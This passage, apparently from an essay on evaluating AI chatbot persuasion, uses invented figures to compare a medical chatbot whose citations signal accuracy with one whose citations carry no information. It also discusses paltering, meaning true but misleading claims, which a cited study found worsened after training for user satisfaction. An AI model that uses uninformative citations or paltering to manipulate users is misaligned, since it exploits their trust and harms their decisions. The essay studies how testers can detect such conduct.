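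Suppose a company offers a medical chatbot in two deployments, A and B. All the figures are invented. In both, users accept 50% of answers shown without a citation and 80% of the same answers shown with one. They don't open the citations, so they accept right and wrong answers equally often. The table shows the effect of the citations per 100 cited answers.

| | Deployment A | Deployment B |
|---|---|---|
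| Cited answers that are right | 85% | 55% |
| Uncited answers that are right | 55% | 55% |
| Extra answers users accept because of the citation | 30 | 30 |
| Extra accepted answers that are right | 25.5 | 16.5 |
| Extra accepted answers that are wrong | 4.5 | 13.5 |

A study that only counted citations and measured their effect on users would give A and B the same score. Users behave identically in both, but the added trust is warranted only in A, because a citation there makes an answer more likely to be right.

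An answer that is right 55% of the time may still be worth accepting if a mistake would do little harm. But suppose accepting a wrong answer about a drug does three times as much harm as accepting a right one does good. The extra trust then produces a net benefit of 12 units in A (25.5 − 3 × 4.5) and a net loss of 24 in B (16.5 − 3 × 13.5). *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found a similar pattern in real people. Those who trusted chatbots more did better on questions the chatbot answered correctly and worse on questions it got wrong.

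Testers could then examine how B produces its citations. Suppose B attaches them just as often to answers to which it assigns low confidence internally, and acceptance falls from 80% to 55% when users learn that B's citations carry no information. Then about five sixths of the citations' effect depended on users treating them as evidence. These users were reasoning much as A's users do, and B exploited the shortcut they relied on. If acceptance had stayed at 80%, the case that the citations bypassed users' reason would be stronger, though some users might already have made up their minds.

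Like the bribed doctor, A could have a good average and still give bad advice in the few cases where someone pays for it. Testers should therefore report separately on answers in which the company has a financial interest.

### Where the measure runs out

Validity is hard to measure when nobody knows the right answer. If a chatbot predicts how a new drug will affect people after 20 years, testers can check whether the study it cites exists and supports the prediction. They can also check how accurate similar predictions about older drugs were. But the new drug may differ from those drugs in ways that matter.

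Value judgments may have no agreed answer. One policy question in the DeepMind experiments was whether the US government should stop funding public broadcasters. Testers can check claims about what the broadcasters cost or whether most Americans support them, but they can't calculate how often an eloquent tone accompanies the correct view of what the government owes its citizens. For such questions, they may have to ask instead whether the developers would have used the tone regardless of what reasons it revealed.

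The measure can also miss true claims used to mislead. For example, a chatbot might say, with a valid citation, that a fund has "demonstrated strong returns" but leave out its high risk. Liang and colleagues call this paltering, and found that it became more harmful after training for user satisfaction. The associated loss to the buyer rose from 0.49 to 0.89 on their scale, while the harm from unsupported claims hardly changed.

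To catch paltering, testers could compare the choices of people who see only the chatbot's selection of facts with those of people who see all the relevant facts. This should work well for a fund, since most investors would want to know about its risk. It would work less well for Anna and Bob's conversation about abortion, because they disagree about which facts are relevant.
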